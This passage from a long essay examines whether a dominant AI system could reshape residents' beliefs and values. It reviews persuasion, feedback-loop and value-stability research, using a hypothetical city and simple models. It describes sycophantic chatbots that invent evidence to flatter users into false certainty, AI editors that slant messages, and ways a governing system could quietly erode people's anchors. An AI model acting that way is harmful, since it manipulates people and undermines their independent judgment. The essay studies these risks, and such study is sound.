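That last result is weak evidence that people's values are safe. The method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would see no distortion to report. The method also examined only single conversations, so it would miss a change that took months. The study had no control group, and some of the people who came to believe in a conspiracy might have done so without Claude.

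The analysis found that users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they got, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answers. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A system that maximised such ratings might therefore offer more verdicts.

### Why small effects need not add up

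It is tempting to multiply. If one conversation moves a resident by 10 points, ten conversations should move her by 100. But each shift fades while the next one is on its way. Suppose every conversation adds *s* points, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total levels off at

$$s + rs + r^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

If she has one conversation a month, with *s* at 10 and *r* at 0.4 (close to what the one-month follow-ups found), her opinion has moved 10 points in total after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. The total never exceeds 17 points, even after thirty years. If the conversations stop, only about 1 point is left three months later.

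More frequent messages have a much larger total effect. An effect that falls to 40% in a month falls to about 97% in a day, so daily messages build up to about 33 times the effect of one. A daily nudge worth only half a point would also take her to nearly 17 points. So a slight slant in an assistant's everyday answers could matter as much as an occasional long argument. But the formula can't hold for strong daily messages, because 10 points a day would add up to about 330 on a 100-point scale. At some point people must have heard the arguments before or have no further to move.

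The formula also assumes that the effect keeps fading at the same rate. At 40% a month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still found a shift of 1.9 points. They used different models from those in the one-month follow-up, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the shift fades very slowly. If each monthly conversation permanently added 1.9 points, a year of them would add about 23. The total therefore depends on whether a second or tenth conversation on the same subject has as much lasting effect as the first, which few studies can address. *Talk2AI* (2026) is one of the few sources of data. It contains the conversations of 770 Italian adults who discussed a single topic with the same AI model in four sessions over four weeks.

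Small effects also have to point the same way to add up. If a system changed the direction of its campaigns whenever residents' complaints changed direction, the effects would largely cancel out. The effects of a consistent slant, like the one Shu and colleagues found in GPT-4o's summaries, can add up.

The effects of a shift can also outlast it if people act before it fades. Someone who leaves her partner on an assistant's advice may change her mind a month later and find that the partner has moved on. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound in this way, because people end up in situations that reflect the distortion instead of what they value. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

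### Why the shifts fade

After these studies, participants went back to a world that the chatbot didn't control, where they could check its claims, talk to friends or read the other side's case. Vargiu and Nai stress that real politics is full of competing messages and that people can ignore a source they dislike. Hackenburg and colleagues add that it is unclear how willing people would be to hold long political conversations with an AI outside a survey. In the city, the system would supply most of the messages, and pupils taught by an AI would talk to it for hours every day.

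None of the follow-ups can show why opinions moved back. People may have settled tendencies that return after a conversation ends, in which case the same would happen in the city whenever the system stopped pushing. Or friends, newspapers and rival politicians may have changed their opinions back, which a system that controlled those sources could prevent. Then *r* would be much closer to 1 in the city than in any of these experiments, and even weak messages could add up to large shifts.

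The chatbots also had no power over the people they talked to. Participants could disagree without risking a permit or a job, so they had less reason to pretend to agree than the city's residents would. A governing system can also make people live under a policy, as the East German state did, while a chatbot in an experiment can only argue for one.

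## The feedback loop between people's views and a system that learns from them

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue for. The city's system might instead learn its opinions from what residents write and say to it. Residents also get much of their information from the system, so some of the opinions it learns from them will be ones they picked up from it. They may therefore have less control over the system than they seem to.

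A feedback loop can form around a question with a right answer, such as how many minutes the tram line adds to an average ambulance journey. Nobody knows, and residents' guesses average four minutes, partly because of a few bad days after the line opened. The system reads their messages and concludes that the delay is about four minutes. A woman who had guessed two asks her assistant, hears "about four" and settles on three. When she complains about the trams the next week, she mentions a three-minute delay, and the system counts her complaint as new evidence. She hasn't timed any ambulances since her first guess, and she changed her number only because of the system's answer. Yet both she and the system are now more confident.

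### How confidence can outgrow the evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. Their model has *N* agents: one AI system and *N* − 1 users. They all try to estimate the same unknown number *μ*, such as the ambulance delay. In every round, each agent makes one observation of *μ*, with some random error, and holds two beliefs:

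- The private belief is the average of the agent's own observations. After ten rounds it rests on ten observations.
- The aggregate belief combines the private belief with what the agent has heard from others. Other agents can see only this one.

The system gives each user's belief a trust weight *λ*₁, and each user gives the system's belief a weight *λ*₂. With a weight of 0.2, a belief that claims to rest on 50 observations counts as if it rested on 10. Users don't talk to each other. The trust matrix records all this, with a row for each listener and a column for each source, and the system first. With three users, for example, it is

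$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

If *p* lists how many observations support each private belief, and *q* how many seem to support each aggregate belief, then

$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t$$

Each agent's new estimate is the average of its sources, weighted in the same way. The agents mistakenly treat whatever they hear as independent evidence. When a user's old opinion comes back to her from the system, she counts it again, and the system does the same with its old answers.

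A round trip from the system to its users and back multiplies this borrowed confidence by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If the product is below 1, the echo fades, and if it is above 1, the echo grows. Qiu and colleagues prove that this decides whether the aggregate estimate, written *ν̂*, ever reaches the truth:

$$\Pr\left[\lim_{t\to\infty}\hat{\nu}_{i,t}=\mu\right]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1\\ 0 & \text{if } (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1\end{cases}$$

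The published theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, but its proof is about the aggregate estimate. The aggregate must be what was intended, because the private estimate averages more and more unbiased observations and so reaches the truth in any case.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. A round trip takes two rounds, so confidence roughly doubles in each. (This growth factor, √4 = 2, is the spectral radius of the matrix, the size of its largest eigenvalue.) Real evidence grows only by one observation per agent per round:

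| Round | Observations by each user | Observations by everyone | Observations each user's confidence would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 505 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,020 | about 1,050,000 |

By round 20, each user is as confident as if she had timed a million ambulances, so timing one more barely changes her view.

She may not be very wrong, because "false" in the theorem only means "not exactly right". In this example, the final estimate is typically off by less than a tenth of the error in a single observation, because it starts from the views of a hundred unbiased people. The more serious problem is that people stop learning. If their early observations shared an error, as they would after a few bad days, nobody would ever correct it. If the city later rebuilt a junction and the delay disappeared, people would still believe it was there.

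### Is the threshold easy to cross?

In theory, a large population crosses the threshold easily. With a million users, weights just above 0.001 are enough. But this assumes that the system adds up its users' confidence, so that a million people repeating its own answer count as a million independent sources. If it gave all its users a combined weight of 1, the condition would become *λ*₂ > 1, and each user would have to trust the system's belief more than her own. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust shrinks as groups grow, and suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

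In the model, lock-in also lasts only as long as the trust does. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that differs between people and changes slowly, provided that the loop as a whole still amplifies. But if people trusted the system much less after round 20, and the product fell from 4 to 0.25, the surplus confidence would halve each round and be gone after another twenty rounds. In a society with many sources, a few embarrassing mistakes might reduce trust that much, but people in the city might keep relying on the system because they had nobody else to ask.

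I think the most serious doubt about the model is that a capable system could avoid the mistake. It has a record of what it told each resident, so it could discount opinions that merely repeat its own answers. It would have good reason to do this if it needed accurate ambulance times, but not if it only sought approval. According to Qiu and colleagues, current training methods treat human feedback as something the AI doesn't influence.

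### A system that doesn't learn from people

Setting *λ*₁ to zero breaks the loop, because the system then broadcasts its own views and ignores people's views. Suppose it always overstates the ambulance delay by six minutes and claims as many observations as the resident has made, and she gives it a weight of 0.2. The system's share of her estimate is 0.2/1.2, or a sixth, so her estimate is one minute too high. That error persists without growing. If the system had a political aim instead of a measurement error, she would absorb part of that aim in the same way.

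A feedback loop can form within a single conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. She starts undecided and doesn't suspect the chatbot of flattery. Each time she says which way she leans, a sycophantic chatbot picks or invents the evidence that best supports her. If it always does this, she becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer in half of the conversations. A chatbot that invents evidence at random, whatever she says, also misleads her, but less often.

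Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies, limiting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts and warning the user about flattery. Both helped, but neither removed the danger. This version of the loop doesn't require retraining a model, so it could repeat many times in an evening. Real chat logs contain some of the same elements. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the logs it analysed attributed grand significance to the user, and that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. Those logs are of conversations that went wrong, so they don't show how common such spirals are.

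### Simulated debates and real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop with language models instead of equations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. Their debate topics came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and gave its own view. The simulated people, who believed it was an expert, then updated their opinions.

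Opinions converged on all four topics. On a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions, the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg debate, the group started in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

The simulated people had instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which may have contributed to these extreme results. The same model also played every part, so the groups may partly have drifted towards its own opinions. The debates introduced no new facts. Qiu and colleagues point out that for lock-in, people must also find it hard to take in contrary evidence, and they want future simulations to include such evidence.

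Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a free website over about a year. During that year, newer versions of the models replaced older ones. The researchers reasoned that if the newer versions had learned from people whom the older ones had influenced, the variety of ideas in users' own messages should start falling faster after each replacement. To measure this variety, they arranged 5.4 million concepts from the conversations in a tree, with related ones close together, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

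The results were mixed:

- Over the year, the variety of these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo.
- After each of the three replacements they could test, the trend turned downwards on the main measure. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo version, though, only two of six measures showed a significant downward turn, and one pointed the other way.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures linked replacements to less variety, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

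Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Other things that changed over time could have caused them. The measure also records what people type about, which may differ from what they believe. A new version that is better at some task could attract more messages about that task without changing anyone's opinion. A year later, in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) still described as unstudied the full loop, in which AI makes people more alike and those people then supply the training data for the same systems.

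### One turn of the loop in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a controlled experiment that followed a single turn of the loop. Fifty people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets, although only half of them were.

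The network exaggerated the bias because doing so made its predictions more accurate. If the faces gave no information and 53% of the answers it learned from were "more sad", it would be right most often by always saying "more sad". It did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with that slight majority. When they trained it on almost perfectly accurate answers with the same majority, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. So when opinions are noisy, a system that gives everyone the single most likely answer could turn a slim majority into unanimity.

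Then 50 new people, who had shown no overall bias beforehand, did the task. After giving each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. By the last block of trials, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad". They gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it. A chain made up only of people had no such effect. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. They picked up less of the bias when Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as a person's.

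Another of their experiments shows that a system can influence people without learning from them. Participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, alongside algorithms with fixed behaviour. A biased algorithm made people more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate by about the same amount, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. To escape lock-in in the model, people would need to reduce their trust in the system, which they are unlikely to do if they can't tell when it is biasing them.

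Glickman and Sharot also tested social judgments. They showed people AI-generated pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures were of white men. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly.

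None of these experiments tested the full feedback loop, because nobody retrained the AI on the answers of the people it had influenced. They are good evidence that one turn of the loop can enlarge a bias, but they can't show whether a second turn would enlarge it further or the bias would level off. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

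A loop can also slow people down without making them all agree. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate *M* of its user's values *V*, and its influence draws her towards that estimate. She also learns from her society, where the values that work best, *E*, change over time. For one person, the rates of change are

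$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V-M)$$

Here *α* is the assistant's influence, *w* is how quickly she learns from the world, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. Because the estimate comes from her past, the assistant pulls her back towards what she used to value. If *E* moves at a steady pace, her values end up out of date by

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) \text{ steps}$$

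With the paper's standard settings (*w* = 0.05, *α* = *λ* = 0.1), that is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant has four times as much influence, it is 100 steps.

People in the model stop using assistants that misjudge their values. But if an assistant lags only slightly behind a user's values, she keeps relying on it and might never notice that both are failing to keep up with a changing world. The paper calls this a trust trap, and finds that flattery makes it harder to escape. After a sudden change in conditions, people with highly influential assistants take much longer to adapt.

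Institutions can fall behind too, if they follow what people value. Suppose they adapt to the average resident as fast as she learns from the world. By the paper's formula, if nobody has an assistant, society then changes at half the pace that outside conditions would set. If everybody has a standard assistant, it changes at a third of the pace that outside conditions would set. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

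Each assistant holds its user near her own past views, which slows change and also preserves the differences between people. But the city's assistants all belong to one system, and the paper finds that if assistants learn from one another faster than from their users, their estimates converge even when the users never meet. A developer could also give every assistant the same fixed values. For example, one community might be best served by a value of +1 and another by −1, while their assistants are drawn as strongly to a fixed value of 0 as to their users. With the standard settings and no contact between them, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Like the faulty stopwatch, a fixed source has a limited effect that lasts as long as people listen to it.

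In this model, updating assistants faster would help, because a larger *λ* shortens the delay. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a different model. Each person starts with one piece of information about a fixed fact, then listens to other people and to an AI that trains on people's current beliefs. The AI's designer doesn't know exactly who listens to whom, but wants to weight those beliefs so that the AI brings them closer to the truth in every plausible case. Such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly, because it then keeps training on beliefs it has just shaped.

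The two papers reach different conclusions because one studies something that changes, so old information becomes outdated, while the other studies a fixed fact with no new evidence, so the first information is the best there will ever be. A city faces both kinds of question, so no single learning speed would be safe for all of them.

### From beliefs to values

A belief about the ambulance delay can be false because the delay has a true value, but there may be no true answer to how much a forest matters. Some of Qiu and colleagues' mathematics would still apply. Suppose half the residents keep finding, from their own experience, that they put the loss of a living forest at 20, while the other half keep finding that they put it at 4. If these experiences replace the ambulance timings in the model, with the product above 1 and no observations by the system, everyone ends up near 12 and grows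 increasingly certain of it, although nobody's own experience supports that number.

This would change what the city does. With the numbers from the earlier forest example, half the residents would have supported clearing the land and half would have opposed it. With a weight of 12, clearing is worth 5 − 0.6 × 12 = −2.2, so they all oppose it. No resident has a fact wrong, so error is no longer the right measure of the loop's effect. The loop has moved each resident's weight 8 points from her baseline and removed a real disagreement.

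The weak point of this extension is trust. A hundred people's reports of a four-minute delay are good evidence about the delay, but their reports that they love forests are very weak evidence of how much one woman loves them. She may ignore those reports, as most people do when they hear that others like coriander, and then *λ*₂ is close to zero. Moral questions are probably somewhere in between, since many people take wide agreement among others as a sign that they could be mistaken. The loop is therefore more plausible for beliefs, and for preferences that rest on them, than for core values.

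*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models values, but it has to assume that the values that work best in a society are the ones to aim for. It acknowledges that this assumption fails when a society changes for the worse. If a city began to turn against the rights of a minority, for example, an assistant that held people to their old values would do some good. The model's population also has no births or deaths, so the model is a better fit for someone who was fifty when the system took over than for someone who grew up with it.

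### Forces that pull the other way

Residents can check the system against the world themselves. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who judged the faces alone started with a clear bias and lost most of it within 100 trials. The model of personal assistants shows how much depends on this kind of direct experience. In one version, a share of what the user sees of the world comes through her assistant, which shows her its estimate of her own values in place of what is really there. With the standard settings, the formula gives these delays:

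| Share of the world she sees through the assistant | How out of date her values are |
|---|---|
| None | 40 steps |
| 50% | 90 steps |
| 90% | 490 steps |
| 99% | 4,990 steps |

Filtering the last few per cent of people's experience would matter far more than filtering the first half. A system that left even a tenth of their experience unfiltered would have much less influence over them than one that left a hundredth. This is somewhat reassuring, because it would be hard for even a dominant system to filter things people see for themselves, such as a late tram or a dead tree, though filtering news from another country would be much easier.

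Contact between people helps only if what they tell each other arrives unchanged. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed. Google's gemma-3-12b-it, for example, shifted the posts it improved towards support on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards opposition.

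Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a network in which people see only edited versions of each other's opinions. The editor has the same effect as an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and whose own opinion never changes. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives 20% weight to that original opinion and 80% to what their neighbours seem to think. If editing moves each message a tenth of the way towards 1, the first messages read as 0.55. People shift towards that, so their next messages start higher, and the editor raises those too. Opinion settles at about 0.64, nearly three times as far from the start as a single edit would take it. The shift grows even though the editor learns nothing from anyone, because people pass it on to each other. It stops at 0.64 only because they keep giving some weight to their original opinion.

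Whoever runs the editing can bias it, perhaps without meaning to. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that has Grok explain posts and found that it supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this to one guideline from the platform.

Independent sources are another check, and a dominant system would threaten them just by being the only system. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a single AI that learns from everybody with several local ones that each learn from the people who know most about one subject. In the city, one might learn about ambulances from paramedics and another about floods from people who live by the river. The local systems reliably improve what people believe, because a mistake about ambulances doesn't spread to floods. Replacing them with one global system makes beliefs worse on at least one subject. A dominant system could keep separate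 local models inside itself, but they would stay independent only as long as it didn't interfere with them.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list other things that could stop people from becoming more alike, including culturally diverse models, adversarial checking and distrust of algorithms. A common remedy is to train new systems on data from before AI or on fresh data from people. They point out that this keeps machine-written text out of the data but can't make the people who supply the data independent again. The city's system might be able to discount its influence on the man who was fifty when it took over by comparing his opinions now with what he wrote before, but it has no earlier record for the girl who learned to read from it.

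## The argument that people's values are too stable to be remade

A man who was fifty when the AI system took over had already spent decades forming his views. According to this argument, the system would fail to change them even if it controlled the news and had every reason to try. When researchers ask adults the same questions year after year, most changes in their answers soon reverse. Identical twins have more similar political attitudes than fraternal twins, so genes probably play a part. Well-funded professional campaigns hardly shift voters. And people who believed whatever they heard would have done badly throughout human history, so evolution should have made us wary. If the argument is right, the system could make the man obey, mislead him about ambulances and get him to praise the trams, but he would still care about the same things.

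### Asking the same people again

Kiley and Vaisey tested their two models, active updating and settled dispositions, on 183 questions from the US General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of adults three times each, about two years apart. The models make different predictions about the third answer. If people update, only the second answer helps to predict it. If they are settled, the first and second answers are equally good clues. So Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight each earlier answer deserved:

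$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\phi\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\, y_1]$$

Here *β* measures how predictable people's answers are, and *φ* is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. *φ* would be 0.5 if people's views were settled and 1 if people only updated. For most questions, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been slips or passing moods, about half of these people, or 129, would have given the new answer again the third time. Instead, 147 did, so about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

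Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of updating for about 40% of the questions. On most questions, less than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and the figure never exceeded 5%. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the same questions with a different statistical method, treating each group of respondents separately. A model of settled dispositions fitted best in 71% of the 536 cases, one of active updating fitted best in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

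One exception was gay rights, where all six questions showed updating in years when leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage and some leading Republicans began to. People who started going to church or switched parties also tended to stick with the change, perhaps because new friends and public commitments held them to it. On a few subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, adults updated until age 30 but not afterwards.

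### Basic values over decades

Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch 2023) used surveys that had followed some people for as long as 36 years, and found lasting change on most of 428 measures. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone who moved at that pace in one direction for thirty years would go from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile, which is roughly the largest shift that China's new politics textbook produced in three years.

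*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) compared such changes with the differences that already existed between people, using 609 questions from seven long-running surveys in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. Setting aside random fluctuation, change during the survey typically accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers, and never for more than 26%. On abortion, civil liberties and trust in other people, it accounted for almost none. The remaining variation came from differences people already had when they entered the survey.

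Many of those questions are about policies, habits or personal finances. To measure something closer to core values, researchers often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, power, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) measured nine of them in 1,599 Dutch people, seven times in twelve years. The average correlation between a person's ranking of the values at the start and at the end was 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. It was highest among baby boomers, at 0.64, and lowest among millennials, at 0.48.

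They also checked whether the people who cared most about a particular value still did so later. The correlation between people's earlier and later answers averaged 0.53 from one survey to the next, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore appeared within a year or two, and probably came from imprecise answers rather than lasting change. A rough calculation that removes the imprecision and assumes steady drift puts the twelve-year correlation near 0.8. Young adults' values can be quite stable too. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start, and found correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

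Average values do shift, however. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used data from 1,209 German peace activists and sympathisers followed for 18 years, and from a representative survey of Germans spanning 26 years. All the groups of values measured kept changing until about age 40. As people aged, they cared more about helping others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, a later study by Smallenbroek and Stanciu of 10,860 people over eleven years, found that values kept changing until late adulthood.

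Both sets of findings can be true, because a correlation only measures whether people keep their places relative to one another. Suppose the resident from the forest example puts the loss of a living forest at 20 points and her neighbour puts it at 10. If the system lowers everyone's figure by 8 points, theirs fall to 12 and 2. Everyone's values have changed a great deal, but the correlation between the old values and the new ones is 1, the maximum.

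The same problem affects the test on American opinions. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that the constant in their equation, *α*, absorbs any change that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, and a single system with a consistent message would produce that kind of change. Vaisey and Kiley partly addressed this with a stricter model, in which average opinion doesn't move either, and it fitted 83% of their cases acceptably. So Americans' opinions mostly weren't shifting together in those years, but nobody was pushing them all in the same direction.

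### What twins can and can't show

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their politics than fraternal twins, and both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, genes probably explain the extra similarity. Researchers express the result as heritability, the share of the variation between people that is associated with genetic differences.

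*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reviews several such studies. A large study in Virginia put the heritability of conservatism at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women, and a study of twins who grew up apart put it at 0.56. According to *Political Attitude and Fertility*, estimates for political attitudes in different cultures range from 0.30 to 0.64. In one of the reviewed studies, genetic influence appeared only after the age of 20, as if people grew into their inherited leanings once they left home. But this pattern may not be general, since *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* looked at two political attitudes and found no significant increase in genetic differences between adolescence and adulthood in either.

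Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, measured in the surroundings those people have had. Even a highly heritable value could change in everyone if their surroundings changed. American support for a ban on interracial marriage, for example, collapsed too fast for genetic change to explain it. A dominant system might even increase heritability while it remade people's values. If it gave every child the same lessons, upbringing would cause less of the remaining difference between them, and genes would account for a larger share.

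Biology probably does limit how much some values can change. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that natural selection gave living things built-in standards that substitute for selection itself, such as the taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison kills it. Even a very persuasive AI system would struggle to make people enjoy hunger or pain. Evolution seems to have left people much freer to differ about beetles, trams and who should have which rights.

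### Why people are hard to persuade

In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own to estimate how much American campaigns change people's choice of candidate. Campaigners contacted some randomly chosen voters, but not others, through channels such as home visits, phone calls and mail. In general elections, the average effect was zero. Effects appeared only in rare cases, for example when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contact long before the election could also change people's preferences, but the effect faded before they voted.

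In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people must be good at filtering what they hear, because communication could not have evolved if listening usually harmed the listener. People compare a message with what they already believe, and consider how the speaker knows it and what the speaker stands to gain. Propaganda therefore works mainly on people who already partly agree with it, as the uneven success of Nazi schooling suggests. Mercier also argues that people who are too tired or distracted to think a message through tend to fall back on their earlier beliefs rather than accept whatever they hear.

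These are good reasons to doubt that a burst of propaganda would remake the man of fifty, but weaker reasons to think he would withstand thirty years of it. A campaign experiment measures the effect of one more message on someone who has already heard hundreds from both sides, in an election where most voters can use party labels to decide whom to support. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could be persuasive in primaries and ballot measures, where those labels help less.

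Mercier's filters would also work less well in the city. A resident judges a source partly by its record, and the system would have given her thousands of correct answers about medicines, tax forms and train times. She can filter only the claims she hears, and she may not think of what she never hears, as in Enke's experiment. If she grew up in the city, the beliefs she checks new messages against may also have come from the system.

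### A model with an anchor

A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. It adapts an idea from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, who in 1990 modelled people who keep giving some weight to their original opinions however often they hear other ones. In each period, a resident's view *x* moves towards her original view with weight *a* and towards the system's message *m* with weight *b*:

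$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a(x_0 - x_t) + b(m - x_t)$$

She stops moving when the two pulls balance, at

$$x^* = \frac{a x_0 + b m}{a + b}$$

Suppose that she originally puts the loss of a living forest at 20 and that the system's message is that it should count for only 4. As before, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the land is living forest. All the weights are illustrative:

| Anchor *a* | Message *b* | How far she moves | Where she settles | Value of clearing the land |
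|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | one third of the way | 14.7 | −3.8 (opposes) |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | half of the way | 12 | −2.2 (opposes) |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | five sixths of the way | 6.7 | +1.0 (supports) |
| 0 | 0.05 | all the way | 4 | +2.6 (supports) |

Even the weakest message eventually moves a resident all the way if the resident has no anchor. If each period is a week and *b* is only 0.001, a resident with an anchor of 0.1 never moves more than 1% of the way, while a resident with no anchor has moved 79% of the way after thirty years and is still moving. So the dispute is mainly about whether people have an anchor and whether the system can weaken it, and less about how persuasive the system is.

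The survey panels are good evidence that most adults have an anchor, at least for a few years at a time, but they can't show that it is permanent. Suppose the resident's anchor moves a thousandth of the way towards her current opinion each week. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.05, her anchor moves less than 7% of the way to the system's message in four years, which a survey with noisy answers could easily miss. After thirty years, her anchor has moved 40% of the way and her opinion 60%. Given enough time, both reach the system's message.

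### What holds people in place

All the evidence for this stability comes from countries with rival parties, newspapers and churches. Edelmann and colleagues leave open whether adults lose the ability or willingness to change, or rarely meet situations that would change them. If they lose the ability, a fifty-year-old's values are fairly safe. If the situations are rare, the stability of those values depends on ordinary life continuing, and a dominant system could disrupt it. Vaisey and Kiley themselves warn that settled attitudes might still change permanently if circumstances did.

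The answers to the gay rights questions support the second explanation. When the signals from political leaders began to change, adults of all ages changed their views, and the changes lasted. Many East Germans also moved towards Western views after reunification, before that convergence stalled. Whole societies changed around these people, so their situation was more like the city than a canvasser's visit. But many people in both cases kept their old views, so these cases do not show that a new environment removes the anchor completely.

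Slow change also matters more if it all goes in one direction. If 1% of residents made a lasting change every two years, always towards the system's view, and none changed back, 14% would have changed after thirty years. At 5%, the highest rate that Kiley and Vaisey found for any question, 54% would have.

Part of what keeps a person's values stable may also lie outside the person. A woman who belongs to a conservation group has friends who expect her at meetings, a shelf of books about forests and a habit of walking in the woods. If a hostile news story makes her doubt the cause, these things help restore her commitment. Their effect would look like a settled disposition in a survey, but a system that ran the city could close the group's meeting room, route her walks elsewhere and introduce her to people with other interests. It could do all this without persuading her of anything. The changes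 in churchgoing and party membership that lasted in the American surveys suggest that such supports can sustain a new way of life as well as an old one.

### Five-year-olds and their parents

Evidence about how people respond to other people may not carry over to a far more capable AI. In 2026, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compared people governed by such an AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They sometimes use pressure or tricks, but often they just point out consequences, work out what she would want if she thought further ahead, or take her somewhere new. She knows so much less than they do that she can't easily tell when they are steering her. Children also tend to pick up their parents' religion and patriotism without anyone arguing for them. Kulveit suggests that adults might come to need the kind of legal protection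 from influence that children have now.

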